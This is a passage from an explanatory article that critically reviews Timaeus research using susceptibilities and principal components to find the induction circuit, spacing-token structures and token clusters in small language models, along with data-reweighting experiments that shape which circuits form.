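For small h, exp(−nβhd) is approximately 1 − nβhd. The average of f therefore changes by −nβh(⟨fd⟩ − ⟨f⟩⟨d⟩), where the expression in brackets is the covariance of f and d. Dividing this change by nβh gives χ. In the example, with nβ = 1 and h = 0.01, the probability of the second sample falls from 0.5 to 0.499, and the average of f falls from 0.2 to 0.1998, a change of −0.02 × 0.01.

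Researchers can thus estimate the effects of many changes to the data without retraining the model. These estimates apply to the sampler's distribution around the checkpoint, though, and the same changes may have different effects in ordinary training.

### Tokens on one side and heads on the other

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the attention-only model with 3 million parameters whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. The model has two layers of eight heads each. Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections, including computer code, legal opinions and scientific abstracts, and arranged the susceptibilities in a response matrix with a row for each token in its context and a column for each head. They standardised every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then ran a principal component analysis on each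 layer separately.

Each component has a score for every token and a loading (a positive or negative weight) for every head, which makes it easier to check than an eigenvector of the weight covariance. A researcher can read the highest-scoring tokens to see what they have in common and compare the heads with ablation results or attention patterns. If the tokens suggest one function and the heads are known for another, the interpretation is probably wrong.

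The matrix also needs only one checkpoint. The covariance of updates cannot separate two circuits that grew at the same rate, but this matrix may separate them if they act on different tokens. As with principal components generally, one component can still mix several circuits.

### Word boundaries and the induction circuit

The components explained these shares of the variance:

| Component | First layer | Second layer |
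|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% |

The first component loads nearly equally on all heads. Word endings, closing brackets and induction patterns score high on it, while word starts and spaces score low. (An induction pattern is a repeated pair of tokens whose second token rarely follows the first in general.) Baker and colleagues interpret this component as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words.

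The second component contrasts word endings with induction patterns. It has positive loadings on the two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token in the first layer, and on the two induction heads in the second layer. All other heads have negative loadings. Earlier studies had assigned these five heads to the induction circuit, although the standard description doesn't include a current-token head.

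This match is unlikely to be luck. Two heads picked at random from the eight in the second layer would be the two induction heads one time in 28. For three heads in the first layer, the chance of a match is one in 56. Baker and colleagues also found the circuit in the second component of three more seeds. The circuit uses differently numbered heads in each seed, so the agreement doesn't come from a head's position in the layer.

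The second component's share of the variance is small mainly because the first is so large. Without the first component, the second accounts for 39% of the remaining variance in the first layer and 45% in the second layer. The second component was also stable when Baker and colleagues redrew the tokens ten times. That check doesn't cover errors from the weight sampler, which affect all tokens together and don't shrink when more tokens are added.

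The opposite signs of the loadings are weaker evidence. Baker and colleagues conclude from them that the induction circuit promotes induction patterns while the other heads tend to suppress them. But principal components are perpendicular, and the first has nearly equal loadings on every head, so the loadings of any later component add up to about zero. Some heads will have negative loadings even if they suppress nothing.

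The third component is harder to interpret, but closing brackets score strongly on it, and three of the five heads that load positively on it were already known to help predict closing brackets.

The order of the components also depends on the matrix. In another analysis, Baker and colleagues averaged the susceptibilities over each text collection and combined all checkpoints from the run. The first three components then explained 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance. The second mainly reflected one previous-token head and the six second-layer heads outside the induction circuit, while the induction heads loaded strongly on the third. Both analyses separate the induction heads from the rest of their layer, but someone who monitored only the second component would see different things in each.

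### What all the heads have in common

Part of the first component may come from the way the susceptibility is computed. The definition treats f as zero unless every weight outside the head has its checkpoint value. As a result, the calculation uses two sets of samples, one in which only the head's weights vary and one in which all the network's weights vary. The product ⟨f⟩⟨d⟩ takes the average of f from the head's samples and the average of d from the whole network's samples. Rearranging the formula gives

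χ = −Cov_head(f, d) + ⟨f⟩_head × (⟨d⟩_network − ⟨d⟩_head).

The first term is the covariance from the earlier example, where the average of f is 0.2. The second term can be much larger. If a token's relative loss is 0.5 higher when the whole network varies, the second term is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, five times the size of the covariance.

For a given token, the average over the whole network's samples is the same for every head, so it adds the same pattern to every column, apart from a scale factor that standardisation largely removes. This would produce a first component with nearly equal loadings on all heads, whatever the individual heads do.

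The tokens with high scores would be those whose predictions worsen most when the whole network is disturbed. Word endings, closing brackets and repeated sequences are plausible examples, because the model predicts them from context and those predictions can get much worse. This explanation would also avoid the odd conclusion that nearly every head suppresses tokens the model is good at predicting. Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between susceptibility and loss, so the component doesn't simply measure how hard each token is to predict. Decomposing the covariance term by itself would show how much of the first component remains.

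The second component is less exposed to this problem, because a pattern shared equally by all columns can't separate the induction heads from the others.

### The induction direction widens during training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training, this time with all 16 heads in one matrix. Among the induction tokens, the share of variance along the second component rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. The induction heads' attention patterns mostly developed in the same period. Plots of the token scores show the induction tokens moving away from the others along the second component.

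The average susceptibility to induction patterns began to rise earlier, slowly from about step 2,000 and quickly from shortly before step 10,000. Heads in the two layers also began to read from and write to shared directions at roughly step 2,000, so the susceptibility may reflect the early, hidden part of the circuit's formation.

Both measurements, however, rely on a list of induction tokens, which someone looking for an unknown ability wouldn't have. The total share of variance outside the first component needs no such list. It grew from 1.2% at step 900 to 4.8% at the end of training. This shows that the heads became more different from one another, but the statistic combines every change in the model.

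Putting both layers in one matrix also makes the second component harder to interpret. Its loadings are mostly positive in the first layer and mostly negative in the second. The previous-token and current-token heads have the largest positive loadings, and the induction heads have the least negative ones. The component therefore partly separates the two layers, and some of its variance may be unrelated to induction.

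### A structure that nobody had described

In the same study, Wang and colleagues found a new structure when they plotted the tokens with UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional points into two or three dimensions and keeps neighbours together as far as possible. A group of spaces and line breaks stuck out from the rest like a fin. These tokens followed long runs of other spacing tokens, and the runs tended to be longer towards the edge of the fin. All four seeds had a fin by the end of training, though it developed differently in some of them.

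Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has a mechanism for counting spaces, perhaps spread over many heads, but they don't explain how it works. The fin isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components, so a search limited to the leading eigenvectors would have missed it.

### Retraining with different weights on the tokens

If the second component links induction patterns to the induction circuit, changing how much a model learns from those patterns should change the circuit. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested this in *Patterning* by retraining the small language model on the same text with different weights on the tokens' losses. To set the weights, they computed susceptibilities for part of the original training data and projected each token onto the second component. They multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 for tokens with strongly negative scores, which are mostly induction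 patterns. Tokens with positive scores kept a weight of 1, and those in between received intermediate weights.

They trained four seeds for each weight and measured how strongly heads showed the induction attention pattern. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and showed the pattern more strongly. The baseline networks, with a weight of 1, usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

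The variance explained by the second component gives a less orderly picture. Wang and Murfet report it for one seed per condition. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Weight on induction-like tokens | First component | Second component | Second component's share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.75% | 2.24% | 53% |
| 1 (baseline) | 94.13% | 2.96% | 50% |
| 0 | 97.07% | 0.98% | 33% |
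| 2 | 94.48% | 2.88% | 52% |
| 4 | 95.84% | 2.16% | 52% |

Removing the induction patterns from the loss cut the second component's share from 2.96% to 0.98%, but doubling or quadrupling their weight didn't increase it. The fall from 2.88% at double weight to 2.16% at quadruple weight is no larger than the difference between the original model and the baseline, neither of which had altered weights, though the baseline trained for fewer steps and repeated a smaller set of text. With one seed per condition, differences of this size can't show a trend.

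The last column shows that the second component accounts for about half of the variance left after removing the first in every model except the one with a weight of 0. The low figure for a weight of 4 therefore reflects a larger first component, not a weaker induction direction. The effect of suppression also appears smaller on this measure, which falls from 50% to 33%.

The response may be flat because the measurements come from the end of training. If extra weight mainly makes the circuit form sooner, the baseline's circuit may be just as strong by then. But the attention scores and the number of induction heads increased with the weight. The variance share can therefore show that the circuit is largely missing, but it doesn't measure how strong the circuit is.

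Even the 0.98% figure needs careful interpretation, because each model has its own principal components. A model without an induction circuit still has a second component, which may describe something else, such as the difference between the layers. More direct evidence comes from the average susceptibility to induction patterns, which was about ten times smaller with a weight of 0 than in the baseline. Susceptibilities to word endings, numbers and some other patterns also changed, so the intervention wasn't completely specific to induction.

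The experiment confirms that the tokens on one side of the component help to build the heads on the other, but it doesn't show that susceptibilities are needed to find those tokens. A simple program could mark repeated pairs of tokens and change their weights directly, which would probably affect the circuit in a similar way. Comparing the two methods would be worthwhile because Wang and Murfet's took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

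They also edited the training text to test the fin. After they replaced long runs of spaces with single ones, the fin in the retrained model lost its shape, even on the original text. In another model, they turned half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, and a similar fin of brackets appeared. But they plotted this model on the edited text, which contains these runs. Running the original model on the same text would show whether the fin came from training or from the tokens in the plot.

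### Choosing between two algorithms

Wang and Murfet also used susceptibilities where the useful training examples were less obvious. They trained transformers to decide whether strings of parentheses are correctly nested. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is wrongly nested, so a network could score perfectly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The omitted strings distinguish the two methods, since a network that counts gets them wrong.

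Researchers measured how much extra copies of each training string would raise the LLC of networks that check nesting and of networks that count. Both solutions fit the training data equally well, so by the free-energy formula, training should favor the one with the lower LLC. They built two datasets and trained 100 networks on each. One dataset had many more strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses, and these strings should raise the LLC of the nesting solution. Average accuracy on the strings omitted from training fell from 0.310 to 0.004, so the networks had learned to count.

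The other dataset was meant to favour nesting by raising the LLC of the counting solution. Accuracy rose to 0.497, as intended, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. The susceptibilities thus identified useful training strings in both cases but correctly predicted the mechanism in only one. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a first-order approximation.

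### Clusters in the Pythia models

Baker and colleagues don't expect principal components to be enough for larger models, which respond to many more patterns. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities. They used 780,000 tokens and Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Before clustering, they subtracted each token's average susceptibility across the heads to remove the pattern common to all heads.

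They connected each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for clusters with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a cluster's connections that lead outside it. They found 510 clusters.

Many clusters reflect what a token does in its context. Asterisks used for multiplication fall into different clusters from those used to format text. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. A language model wrote the cluster labels and the researchers reviewed them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

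Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features that a sparse autoencoder found in the activity of a larger model, Pythia-70M. They found a matching feature for 259 clusters, or 50.8%. They caution against overinterpreting this figure, because several features can be active on the same token, whereas each token belongs to at most one cluster. A match can also be easy to get. For example, any feature that responds to a punctuation mark may match a cluster that contains only uses of that mark.

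The clusters remained fairly compact when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities with larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters had conductance well below 1, while random groups of tokens had conductance of about 1. Random groups are a weak comparison because many clusters consist of a single repeated token. Comparing the clusters with random groups of the same token in different contexts would show whether the larger models also preserve the distinctions in function.

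Searching the larger models directly produced fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that distances between tokens become noisier. The number of clusters the method finds may therefore fall even when a model has more structure.

These results mainly test the data side of the method. The labels describe tokens, and a cluster of similar tokens doesn't by itself identify the heads that process them. Earlier work had already identified the heads in the induction circuit. The 510 clusters would need ablations or similar tests before anyone could call them circuits.

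### Dependence on settings and on one group

Baker and colleagues write that it is still poorly understood how susceptibilities depend on the sampler's settings, which include its step size, the number of samples and the strength of its pull toward the checkpoint. Wang and Murfet used smaller steps and more samples than the earlier study of the model's development. For the same original model, the second component explained 2.24% of the variance in their analysis and 2.62% in the earlier one. This difference is small compared with the effect of suppressing induction patterns, but about half as large as the difference between the results for weights of 2 and 4.

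The result also depends on how the researchers prepare the matrix. The second component matches the known circuit most clearly when they standardise each head and analyse the layers separately. Without standardisation, the heads separate less cleanly. The researchers can recognise a good choice because they already know the circuit, but someone studying an unfamiliar model would have no known circuit to compare against.

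Baker and colleagues also compared each token's susceptibility with a more familiar measure, the change in the token's loss after a head is removed. The correlation was negligible for the two heads and two text collections they tested. They take this as evidence that susceptibilities provide new information, but it could also mean that susceptibilities mostly reflect the pattern common to all heads. Neither head belongs to the induction circuit, so a more useful test would be to repeat the comparison for the induction heads with the common pattern removed.

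All four papers come from Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how neural networks develop, and they share several authors. Some of the researchers also took part in the earlier studies that identified the circuit's heads. Agreement between these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

Cost may discourage outside researchers from replicating this work on larger models. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to compute susceptibilities for one checkpoint of a model with 410 million parameters, and about $5,000 for one checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion. At those prices, 29 checkpoints, the number they used for the small model, would cost about $58,000 for the 410-million-parameter model and $145,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.
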